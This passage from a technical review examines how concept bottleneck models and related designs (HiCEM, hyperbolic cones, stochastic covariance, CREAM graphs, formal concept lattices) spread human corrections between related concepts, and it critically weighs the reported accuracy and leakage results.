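The reduction in corrections is large, but the gain in accuracy for a given number of corrections is smaller. Judging by the published areas under the curves, average accuracy over all 28 steps on CUB rose from about 87.9% to 89.7%. Accuracy rises slowly near its maximum, so a gain of a point or two there can save many corrections.

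Realignment helps partly by improving the choice of which concept to correct next. In these experiments, the simulated person always corrected the concept whose predicted probability was closest to 0.5. Once someone has confirmed a white wing, realignment makes the prediction for a white belly more certain, so the person can correct a different concept next. Using the updated values to choose corrections helped much more than using them only to predict the label.

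When corrections came in random order, a network trained on random corrections did notably better than one trained on corrections to the most uncertain concepts. This dependence on order could matter in practice, because real users may correct concepts in an order that matches neither kind of training.

The improvement was much smaller on CelebA, the third dataset, where the total concept loss over all corrections fell from 1.59 to 1.52, compared with 6.71 to 3.15 on CUB. Singhi and colleagues point out that they used only eight CelebA concepts, some of them noisy. The difference may also be because CUB and AwA2 are unusually easy for this method. CUB's concept labels depend only on the species, and Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, note that AwA2's concepts follow class profiles too. On these datasets, a realignment network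 can learn to recognise a class from a few answers and fill in the rest of its profile, whereas CelebA's concepts vary from face to face. Testing the method on a larger dataset with concepts labelled separately for each image would show how much of the gain depends on class profiles.

Realignment doesn't use concept vectors. Like the label basis, it shows that relationships in the annotations are useful, but not whether the original model has learned them.

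### Spreading corrections in one direction

Newer models are designed to spread corrections to related concepts. Some use a covariance matrix, which Marcou and colleagues extend to unnamed variables, and others use a hierarchy. In an example from *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a model mistook a locker room for a server room. Correcting "electrical equipment" also corrected "circuit breaker" and "technical equipment", and the model then labeled the image correctly. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) connects concepts through prototypes, which are stored examples of image parts. A correction can switch off every prototype that conflicts with it, which may change other concepts those prototypes supported.

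Two other models use a causal graph. In *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), correcting a concept updates only the concepts it influences. *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (Chen and Zhao, 2026) combines a neural network's predictions with probabilities computed from a causal graph. In the paper's example, learning that a patient smokes should raise the estimated probability of lung cancer.

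Correcting an effect should also update the prediction for its cause, but strictly causal updating prevents this. Suppose 20% of patients smoke, and lung cancer affects 10% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers. If a doctor confirms that a patient has lung cancer, the probability that the patient smokes rises from 20% to about 71%. Strictly causal updating instead treats the correction as if someone had given the patient lung cancer, which wouldn't make the patient any more likely to be a smoker. Correcting a concept normally adds information about the patient without changing the patient, so the evidence should spread in both directions.

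Both papers test their models by correcting causes before effects. This order makes the limitation less visible, because the models rarely have to infer a cause from its effect. Testing corrections in random order as well would be useful.

### When a correct answer makes the prediction worse

Corrections can do harm even when they are right. Almudévar and colleagues found that ordinary CBMs sometimes made more errors after several corrections. Verghese and colleagues measured this kind of harm on CUB. They trained models with 50 named concepts and some unlabelled units, then corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. They counted an order as harmful if, at any point, the average label loss was higher than with no corrections.

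One version of the model had been trained to predict well once every concept was correct. It benefited from a full set of corrections, but 91.2% of the correction orders increased the loss at some point. Adding a training penalty for any single correction that increased the loss reduced this to 51.4%. The increases were small, with the worst averaging 0.0054 before the penalty and 0.0004 after it, and accuracy hardly changed.

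Verghese and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar combinations of concepts cause some of this harm. Another possible cause is that the unlabelled units stay fixed while the concepts change, and the paper doesn't test the two separately. Spreading corrections to related concepts would test the first explanation, since it should make the combinations more familiar.

But spreading a correction also spreads any mistake in it, and Raman et al. and Singhi et al. both assume that the person making corrections is always right. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares perfect corrections with those from an expert and from a language model on a robot classification task. Without corrections, a CBM's accuracy was 83.9%. With up to one correction per robot, it rose to 95.2% for perfect corrections, 89.8% for the expert's and 84.7% for the language model's. Allowing the expert up to three corrections didn't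 help, as accuracy was 89.0%.

The same benchmark includes an energy-based model, which adjusts related concepts after a person corrects one. In one test, its accuracy fell from 86.9% to 83.4% after up to one error-free correction, so spreading a correction to related concepts can reduce accuracy even when the person makes no mistakes.

More accurate concepts don't guarantee better decisions either. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, people's corrections usually made the concept values more accurate, but task accuracy didn't improve to match. The paper concludes that the models were mostly not aligned with the concepts people chose to adjust.

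### Corrections on changed data

People are most likely to need to correct concepts when images differ from the training data, for instance because an X-ray is noisy. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, found that CEMs respond poorly to corrections on such images. They added specks of random noise to test images. Once they had corrected every concept, an ordinary CBM was as accurate on the noisy images as on clean ones, but a CEM was still much less accurate on the noisy ones.

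This happens because a correction replaces all the information an ordinary CBM uses about a concept, but only part of what a CEM uses. In the crow example, setting p to 1 for "black wing" gave the vector (2.0, 0.5) and added 1.75 to the crow score. The network computes that vector from the photograph. If noise changes it to (0.5, 1.5), the same correction lowers the crow score by 0.25 (0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25), even though crow is the right species. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning, because the extra information that helps on clean images becomes harmful on noisy ones.

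Their alternative, MixCEM, gives each concept a fixed vector and adds an adjustment computed from the image:

c⁺ = c̄⁺ + (1 − H(p)) · r⁺(x).

Here c̄⁺ is the fixed "present" vector, r⁺(x) is the adjustment and H(p) is the detector's uncertainty, from 0 to 1. The "absent" version works the same way. At p = 0.95, the model keeps about 71% of the adjustment. At p = 0.5, it keeps none, so a correction has the same effect on every image. This works only if the detector's uncertainty rises on unfamiliar images, as it did in the tests. On noisy AwA2 images, with only a tenth of the concepts available, corrected MixCEMs outperformed corrected CEMs by up to about 48%. On clean CUB photographs without corrections, the two were about equally accurate.

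The study also compares each model with a classifier that is given only the corrected concepts, not the image. A model that does worse than this classifier would be more accurate if it ignored the image. On noisy data, MixCEM was the only design with such extra information that usually did at least as well as this classifier. The same comparison would be a good test of basis-aided intervention and realignment, because it would show whether filling in the missing concepts improves on using the person's answers alone.

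Noise leaves the relationships between concepts intact, but other changes, such as a move to a new region, do not. Suppose 80% of grey-winged birds in the training photographs have grey tails, and a detector identifies grey tails correctly 70% of the time. For these birds, copying the value from wing to tail is more accurate than using the detector. In a region where only 50% of grey-winged birds have grey tails, the detector is more accurate.

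A label predictor can also depend on an outdated relationship. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) describes a test in which most training pictures of beds included cats, while the test pictures had dogs instead. Setting the concept "cat" to zero reduced a linear CBM's accuracy on beds to 0%. A person who correctly told the model that there was no cat would have much the same effect.

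Causal relationships may hold up better than correlations when the data change. Chen and Zhao report that their model did only slightly better than others on ordinary test data, but much better on transformed images, images altered to fool the network, and data in which a misleading correlation had changed. However, they assume that the causal graph is already known and that no hidden factor influences several of its variables at once.

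With any of these methods, users can check whether the relationships still hold. Each time they correct a concept that the method has already filled in, they can record whether the filled-in value and the detector's original prediction were each right. If the detector is right more often, they should stop spreading corrections to that concept.

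## Models built to represent relationships

Most methods for spreading corrections keep the relationships between concepts outside the model, for example in a table of co-occurrences. Several newer models build the relationships in, storing them in the concept vectors, the geometry of the space that holds the vectors, a covariance matrix, or a graph or lattice.

### In the concept vectors

Hill and colleagues designed the hierarchical concept embedding model (HiCEM), a CEM in which a concept can have sub-concepts, such as "onions" and "carrots" under "vegetables". Because few datasets have labels for both levels, they also designed Concept Splitting, which looks for sub-concepts in a CEM trained only on the broader concepts.

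This can work because a CEM's vectors contain more information than its concept labels. In one test, each image shows two handwritten digits from 0 to 6, and the label is their sum. The only labelled concepts are whether each digit is greater than three, which isn't enough to determine the sum. A CBM got only 23% of the sums right, while a CEM got 92%, so the CEM's vectors must carry a good deal of information about which digits are in the image.

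Concept Splitting extracts that information in four steps:

1. Run the trained CEM on the training images and record one concept's mixed vector for each image.
2. Separate the vectors for images where the CEM predicts that the concept is present from those where it predicts that the concept is absent.
3. Train a sparse autoencoder on each group. It learns a large set of features and rebuilds each vector from a small number of them.
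4. Treat each feature as a possible sub-concept, present on the images that activate it.

Features from the first group are positive sub-concepts, which can occur only when the parent concept is present, and features from the second are negative sub-concepts, which can occur only when it is absent. One feature in the digit test meant "the top digit is 6", judging by the images that activated it.

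When Hill and colleagues replaced the CEM's vectors with artificial ones that encoded the digits perfectly, the average AUC for predicting the sub-concepts rose from 0.93 to 1.00. By the same reasoning, a CEM with less leakage would leave fewer sub-concepts to find.

The method may also save less labelling than it seems. Each autoencoder has 12,288 features, about 32 of which are active for a typical 16-number vector. On every dataset except ImageNet, the researchers kept only the features that matched a concept from a held-out list of human annotations with an AUC above 0.7. A user without such annotations would have to look through the features to find the meaningful ones.

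A HiCEM then learns the coarse concepts and the chosen sub-concepts together:

1. As in a CEM, two layers turn the image network's output into a "present" and an "absent" vector for each coarse concept. These are only preliminary.
2. For each positive sub-concept, another layer turns the preliminary "present" vector into a vector for that sub-concept. A shared scoring layer converts this into a probability.
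3. The parent's final "present" vector is the sum of its sub-concepts' vectors, each multiplied by its probability. The highest of these probabilities is p⁺.
4. The negative sub-concepts produce the final "absent" vector and p⁻ in the same way.
5. The probability of the parent is p = ½(p⁺ + 1 − p⁻), and the model uses it to mix the two vectors.

Suppose the parent concept is "the first digit is greater than three". Among the digits 4 to 6, the model gives its highest probability, 0.9, to "the digit is 6". Among 0 to 3, it gives its highest probability, 0.3, to "the digit is 3". The probability of the parent concept is then ½(0.9 + (1 − 0.3)) = 0.8.

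This formula suits digits because the sub-concepts cover every case, which is harder to achieve for vegetables. If an image contains only a leek and the model has no sub-concept for leeks, p⁺ and p⁻ might both be 0.1, and the probability of vegetables would be 0.5. The formula also permits contradictions. With p⁺ = 0.9 for onions and p⁻ = 0.95 for something that occurs only without vegetables, the probability of vegetables is 0.475, so the model would predict onions but no vegetables. Training should make such cases rare, but the architecture doesn't rule them out.

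The hierarchy is stricter when a person intervenes. Confirming "onions" sets its probability to 1 and correctly marks "vegetables" as present. It also sets every other positive sub-concept of "vegetables" to zero, although onions and carrots can appear together. PseudoKitchens, a dataset of computer-drawn kitchens made by Hill and colleagues, includes a vegetable pasta recipe with onions and a random selection of vegetables. Confirming the onions in such a kitchen would remove any carrots from the model's representation, and then confirming the carrots would remove the onions. The rule is reasonable for digits and for the main colour of a bird's wing, and a designer could restrict it to such cases.

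### What the HiCEM results support

To check whether people recognise the sub-concepts, Hill and colleagues split 55 coarse concepts on ImageNet and used CLIP to choose a name for each sub-concept from 20,000 English words. They asked 20 people whether each name was an example of its parent concept. The answer was "yes" or "they are the same" 67.9% of the time, compared with 4.0% for random words. When shown an image that supposedly had the sub-concept, participants agreed that it did 54.8% of the time, compared with 0.9% for random images.

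The method finds something meaningful, but random words are a weak control. The 67.9% includes 7.3% who answered "they are the same", even though a synonym for the parent isn't a sub-concept. The participants were mostly students, colleagues, friends and family of the researchers. A stronger control would apply the same naming procedure to groups of similar images found without a CEM.

On the other datasets, HiCEMs predicted the sub-concepts with an average AUC of 0.85 to 0.93. A flat CEM trained with the same sub-concepts and the coarse concepts in a single list did equally well, so this performance is due to the discovered labels rather than the hierarchy.

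Label accuracy doesn't favour the hierarchy either:

| Dataset | CEM, coarse concepts only | CEM with sub-concepts | HiCEM without sub-concept labels | HiCEM with sub-concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit sums | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Shapes | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| CUB | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| AwA2 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| PseudoKitchens | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

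The differences are small except on CUB, where the flat CEM with sub-concepts scores 0.79 and the HiCEM 0.74. The evidence for the hierarchy therefore comes from interventions. On CUB and PseudoKitchens, correcting sub-concepts raised accuracy more in HiCEMs than in flat CEMs with the same sub-concepts, though some corrections had no effect or slightly reduced accuracy.

That comparison is hard to interpret for two reasons. On CUB, the HiCEM started about five points lower, so it had more room to improve. Each correction in a HiCEM also changes more concepts, because confirming a sub-concept confirms its parent and rules out its siblings. Ruling out the siblings will usually be right on CUB, where the sub-concepts are the colours of body parts. If applying the same two rules by hand to a flat CEM closed the gap, the special architecture would be unnecessary.

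The architecture may still improve the concept basis. In a CEM, one concept's vector can shift without changing any prediction, because the label predictor has separate weights for each concept. A HiCEM adds the vectors for "onions" and "carrots" before the label predictor uses them, so the two share the same weights. Shifting "onions" alone would change the sum by an amount that depends on the probability of onions in each image, so no constant could cancel the change. The distance between siblings is therefore less arbitrary than in a CEM, though concepts with different parents still have separate weights. This is a deduction from the design, as Hill and colleagues don't measure neighbour overlap in HiCEMs.

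*Digging Deeper* extends both methods to deeper trees, such as one that goes from "fruit" to "apple" to "red apple". Its autoencoder has a second set of features under each first-level feature, which can be active only when that first-level feature is. On a new version of PseudoKitchens, the average AUC was 0.80 for sub-concepts and 0.79 for the level below. Label accuracy stayed within about one point of a HiCEM's on every dataset, though some corrections again reduced it.

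The deeper model, Deep-HiCEM, also drops the formula for p and scores the parent directly from its two preliminary vectors. A leek can therefore count as a vegetable without having its own sub-concept. However, this loosens the link between the levels, because a parent's probability no longer depends on those of its sub-concepts.

### In the geometry

The distance between two concepts is the same in both directions, so *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* represents one-way relationships by giving each concept a cone as well as a position. "Dog" counts as a kind of "animal" if the point for "dog" lies inside the cone for "animal", and the point for "animal" need not lie inside the cone for "dog".

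The cones are in hyperbolic space, whose volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre. The number of nodes in a branching tree grows in a similar way, so there is room to keep the branches apart. General concepts are near the centre and have wide cones, while specific ones are further out and have narrow cones. The angle from a cone's axis to its edge is

ω = arcsin(2K / (√c · ‖v‖)),

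where ‖v‖ is the length of the concept's vector, c is the curvature of the space (0.1) and K is a constant (0.04). A concept with a vector of length 0.3 has an angle of about 57°, and one with length 0.5 has an angle of about 30°.

An image is a point in the same space. If it lies at an angle φ from a concept's axis, that concept's activation is

a = max(0, η − φ/ω).

The constant η sets how strict the test is. At η = 1, a concept is active only if the image is inside its cone. The paper tests looser values from 1.2 to 1.5. At 1.5, an image 39° from the axis of a 30° cone has an activation of 1.5 − 1.3 = 0.2, although it is outside the cone.

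The model needs no concept annotations, and only its final label predictor needs training. The positions come from HyCoCLIP, a hyperbolic relative of CLIP trained on 20 million image-text pairs, and a language model can suggest the concept names. Because the text encoder is frozen, the concept vectors are the same in every run, so the basis is perfectly stable for the same reason as the label basis. However, its relationships come from HyCoCLIP's training text and may not match those in the dataset.

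The paper's measurements don't support its description of the activations as "hierarchically consistent by construction". In a perfectly consistent model, a parent concept such as "building" would be active every time its child, such as "school", was active, giving a rate of 1. On SUN397, a set of scene photographs, the measured rate was 0.84 at η = 1.5 but only 0.17 at η = 1.2.

The cones improve consistency. Replacing them with ordinary cosine similarity in the same HyCoCLIP network reduced it from 0.84 to 0.44 at the looser setting and from 0.17 to 0.05 at the stricter one. It is less clear whether hyperbolic space is necessary. A non-hyperbolic model trained on a hierarchy, with 20 times as much data, was more consistent on ImageNet at η = 1.5 (0.82 compared with 0.75) but less consistent at η = 1.2 (0.20 compared with 0.33).

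The gains in accuracy are largest when only a few concepts may contribute to a prediction. With ten active concepts on ImageNet, the hyperbolic model had 34.6% accuracy, compared with 15.5% for a standard bottleneck on the same network. With no limit, the figures were 58.1% and 57.9%. The geometry is therefore useful for short explanations but adds little when the model can use every concept. On CUB, the hyperbolic model reached only 45.3%, and the paper describes its approach as generally poorly suited to such data. Bird species differ in local details such as a spotted wing, and a hierarchy of word meanings captures little of that detail.

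When a person suppresses a concept, the model also suppresses every concept inside its cone. For example, switching off "animal" also switches off "dog". In a simulation where someone switched off wrongly active concepts, the model corrected its label on 19% more images than the standard bottleneck did. The paper gives no rule by which confirming "dog" would switch on "animal".

### In a covariance matrix

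*Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024) represents relationships as correlations between concept scores. For each concept, an ordinary CBM predicts a single logit, the number that σ converts into a probability. A stochastic CBM instead predicts a multivariate normal distribution over all the logits, with a mean for each concept and a covariance for each pair. The training loss encourages sparse connections between concepts.

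When a person corrects some concepts, the model updates the rest with the standard formula for a conditional normal distribution. For two concepts,

new mean of concept 2 = μ₂ + (Σ₁₂/Σ₁₁) · (z₁ − μ₁),

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the original means, Σ₁₁ is the variance of concept 1, Σ₁₂ is the covariance and z₁ is the corrected logit.

Suppose the logits for "grey wing" and "grey tail" each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a covariance of 0.8, so each concept starts with a probability of 0.5. If a person confirms the grey wing and the model sets its logit to 2, the mean logit for "grey tail" rises to 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.83. Its variance falls from 1 to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. Allowing for this remaining uncertainty lowers the probability to about 0.82.

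The covariance can also be negative, so the presence of one concept can make another less likely. With a covariance of −0.8 between "white underparts" and "black belly", confirming the white underparts would reduce the probability of a black belly from 0.5 to about 0.17. Averaging the values of neighbouring concepts cannot do this. The image still matters because it determines the means.

One-way relationships are harder, though different starting probabilities can partly imitate them. Suppose "vegetables" has a mean of 0 and "onions", which are rarer, a mean of −2, again with variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.8:

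- Setting "onions" to 2 raises it by 4, so the mean for "vegetables" rises to 3.2, a probability of 0.96.
- Setting "vegetables" to 2 raises the mean for "onions" only to −0.4, a probability of 0.40.
- Setting "onions" to −4, to mark it as absent, lowers the mean for "vegetables" to −1.6, a probability of 0.17.

The first two results are sensible, but the third is not, because many meals with vegetables have no onions. The logits are linearly related, so lowering one has as much effect as raising it by the same amount.

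The result also depends on the logit chosen for a correction. If the model had set "grey wing" to 4 instead of 2, the probability of a grey tail would have been 0.96. Marcou and colleagues use the same percentiles as Koh and colleagues. For a concept that fewer than 5% of images have, even the 95th percentile might be a low probability, so confirming the concept could lower its score.

A correction in their model also updates its unnamed variables. Verghese and colleagues found that some corrections are harmful, and if the harm comes from unlabelled units that stay fixed, updating the unnamed variables might help.

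A stochastic CBM needs the same concept labels as an ordinary one. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* shows how to add the covariance to an already trained CBM. Tests by other researchers give mixed results on accuracy. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that on CUB, a stochastic CBM predicted 90.3% of concept labels correctly, compared with 80.9% for an ordinary CBM, but only 70.6% of species, compared with 73.8%. The stochastic CBM also took about nine times as long to train.

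### In a graph

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* introduces CREAM, in which a person draws a graph of the permitted connections before training. Its edges run between concepts and from concepts to labels. In a graph for pictures of clothing, "clothes" connects to "tops", and "tops" connects to the labels "T-shirt", "pullover" and "shirt", so "clothes" can affect those labels only through "tops".

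The model enforces the graph by fixing weights at zero. Each concept has its own block of hidden numbers, and the model computes the concept's score from that block and its parents' blocks. If the graph has no edge from "shoes" to "tops", the hidden numbers for "shoes" cannot affect the score for "tops". Edges in both directions between two concepts represent a correlation, and a single edge represents a one-way connection.

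An edge permits a relationship but doesn't require one. With an edge from "clothes" to "tops", training can still produce a model that gives "tops" a higher probability than "clothes". The exception is mutual exclusion, which CREAM enforces by applying a softmax to each exclusive group so that the group's probabilities add up to 1. If three wing colours have logits of 2, 0 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, and raising one must lower the others.

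The edges also need not be causal, and the paper calls causality "a guiding analogy". In its graph for predicting whether a celebrity is smiling, arrows run from "high cheekbones" to "narrow eyes" and from both to "smiling", although smiling more plausibly causes the other two.

The clearest result concerns leakage. With a deliberately incomplete set of eight concepts for the clothing pictures, even perfect knowledge of the concepts would allow a linear label predictor to be right only 60% of the time. An ordinary CBM reached 91.2%, so it must have used information that the concepts shouldn't carry. The paper then tested which parts of CREAM prevent this:

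| Edges that the model enforces | Label accuracy without softmax groups | Label accuracy with softmax groups |
|---|---|---|
| Between concepts only | 90.3% | 67.6% |
| From concepts to labels only | 57.3% | 57.3% |
| Both | 57.4% | 57.1% |

The edges between concepts removed almost none of the excess by themselves. Mutual exclusion between concepts removed most of it, and restricting which concepts could affect which labels removed all of it. The paper counts leakage only when accuracy exceeds 60%, so a model below that level could still carry extra information that doesn't improve its predictions.

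To recover the lost accuracy, CREAM can add a side channel, which passes unnamed information from the image straight to the labels. This raised accuracy on the clothing pictures to 92.4%. Training switches the channel off at random to keep the model from relying on it too much. On CUB, CREAM with a side channel kept nearly the same accuracy after the researchers removed up to 55% of the concepts. They present this as a strength, but it also shows how easily the side channel can replace the concepts, and correcting the concepts does not change the side channel.

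On CUB with all the concepts, CREAM got 72.9% of species right with a side channel and 71.1% without one. An ordinary CBM got 74.4% with a side channel and 73.8% without one. CREAM's concept accuracy was 86.8%, compared with the CBM's 80.9%. But if "absent" marks are as common in this test as in CUB generally, both models did worse than they would have by always answering "absent", so their concept accuracies are weak evidence of which design is better.

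CREAM can pass a correction down the graph, so that correcting "clothes" updates "tops". To do this, it has to calculate the hidden numbers from the corrected score, which is possible only if each concept has a single hidden number. This restriction slightly reduces accuracy.

The paper also describes three other families of models:

- Autoregressive models predict concepts one after another, and each prediction can depend on the earlier ones.
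- Causal models use a graph of causes and effects, which either comes from an expert or emerges from the data.
- Energy-based models learn a score for how well a combination of concepts and labels fits together.

On CUB, the autoregressive model was the best at predicting concepts (94.2%) but the worst at predicting species (67.0%), and it took 14 times as long to train as a CBM. One causal design was too slow for CUB's large graph, and the other couldn't represent the graph's two-way connections. The researchers couldn't get satisfactory results from an energy-based model.

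### In a lattice

A tree allows each concept only one parent, but a cat is both a feline and a domesticated animal. Vemuri, Adhikari and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Concept Lattices are Good Semantic Scaffolds for Concept-Based Learning*, use a structure that allows both. They build it automatically from a table of which classes have which attributes. (An attribute here is what the rest of this text calls a concept.)

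The building block is a formal concept, which pairs a set of classes with a set of attributes. The attributes must be exactly those that all the classes share, and the classes must be exactly those that have all the attributes. Suppose dogs, cats and tigers are all animals and vertebrates, cats and tigers are feline, and dogs and cats are domesticated. There are four formal concepts:

| Classes | Attributes they share |
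|---|---|
| Dog, cat, tiger | Animal, vertebrate |
| Cat, tiger | Animal, vertebrate, feline |
| Dog, cat | Animal, vertebrate, domesticated |
| Cat | Animal, vertebrate, feline, domesticated |

Moving down the lattice adds attributes and removes classes. The formal concept for the cat lies below both the feline pair and the domesticated pair. "Dog" by itself isn't a formal concept because cats have every attribute that dogs have in this table.

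The researchers train the network to predict general attributes in early layers and specific ones in later layers, because networks build up features in that order. To choose the layers, they group the activations in each part of the network into as many clusters as there are classes. They then count the classes in an average cluster and look for a level of the lattice whose formal concepts contain a similar number. At each chosen layer, the network predicts the attributes for the matching level and a set of possible classes. For example, whiskers and fur might narrow the classes to cats, dogs, lions and tigers, and "domesticated" would later leave only cats and dogs.

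| Model | ImageNet100 | AwA2 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 88.3% | 90.4% | 76.6% |
| CEM | 86.5% | 93.1% | 77.3% |
| Stochastic CBM | 86.0% | 90.4% | 79.1% |
| Lattice model | 91.9% | 92.1% | 79.5% |
| Lattice model, all attributes after the last layer | 88.4% | 88.3% | 82.4% |
| Lattice model, hierarchy from GPT-4 | 91.5% | 92.7% | 80.4% |

The lattice model was more accurate than a CBM on all three datasets. Its intermediate layers also separated the classes better, although this is partly what they were trained to do. Spreading the attributes across layers helped on ImageNet100 and AwA2 but not on CIFAR-100. A model using a hierarchy that GPT-4 generated from the same table was about as accurate as the lattice model, so the benefit probably comes from training with general and specific groups rather than from the mathematics of formal concepts.

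Vemuri and colleagues argue that the lattice also reduces leakage. When they switched off a random 1% of the attributes, accuracy on ImageNet100 fell from 91.9% to 60.6% with the lattice but only from 91.5% to 89.2% with GPT-4's hierarchy. They conclude that the GPT-4 version must be getting its information from somewhere other than the attributes. Another possible explanation is that the lattice model is fragile. Each layer multiplies its class scores by the previous layer's, so a class that one layer eliminates rarely comes back. A single wrong attribute in an early layer could therefore rule out the right answer.

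Users can also choose which layer to intervene on. If a model mistakes a dog for an elephant, a general attribute is probably wrong, while mistaking a dog for a cat suggests an error in a specific one. On ImageNet100, correcting attributes at the layer where the right class dropped out fixed more mistakes than correcting them at the last layer. However, finding that layer requires knowing the right class, and a user who knows it has little need for the model's prediction.

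### Comparing the designs

| Design | Relationships it can represent | What someone must supply | Main evidence that it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiCEM | Kinds within kinds, as a tree | Coarse concept labels, names for the sub-concepts | Sub-concept corrections raise accuracy more than in a flat CEM on two datasets |
| Hyperbolic CBM | Kinds within kinds, similarity of meaning | Concept names, a pretrained hyperbolic model | Higher accuracy with few active concepts |
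| Stochastic CBM | Positive and negative correlations | Concept labels | One correction updates several concepts |
| CREAM | One-way and two-way connections, mutual exclusion | Concept labels, a graph | Less leakage when concepts are missing |
| Lattice model | Shared sets of attributes, with several parents allowed | A table of classes and attributes | Higher accuracy than a CBM on three datasets |

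No design covers all six kinds of relationship described earlier. An autoregressive model comes closest in principle because it can represent any joint distribution of the concepts, but it cannot represent which concepts cause others.

A stochastic CBM learns correlations between concepts from the same labels as any CBM, so their accuracy depends on the sample. CREAM instead uses a graph that can contain knowledge the sample lacks, such as the fact that two wing colours exclude each other. But if an expert leaves out an edge that matters, more data will not restore it. For uncertain parts of the graph, the paper recommends connecting all the concepts in both directions, which avoids missing edges but gives up most of the graph's benefit there.

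None of these designs reliably improves label accuracy. In tests by Vemuri and colleagues, a flat CEM was the most accurate model on AwA2. In the CREAM paper's comparison on CUB, the most accurate concept-based model was an ordinary CBM with a side channel. Choosing a model with relationships makes more sense when people will correct it often, when explanations have to be short, or when a rule such as mutual exclusion must always hold.

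When correcting one concept should also update others, the choice of model depends on how the correction should spread. If confirming one concept should change the estimates of many others by varying amounts, a covariance matrix is the most natural choice, and it can be added to an existing concept bottleneck model. If one concept logically implies another, a fixed rule is safer than a learned correlation and doesn't need a special architecture.

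To test how much the relationships themselves contribute, researchers could train each model twice, once with the right structure and once with a wrong one of the same size. They could shuffle a HiCEM's sub-concepts among the parents, and place the same number of edges at random in CREAM. If the wrong structure worked equally well, the gains would have to come from the extra labels, layers or restrictions rather than from how the concepts are related.
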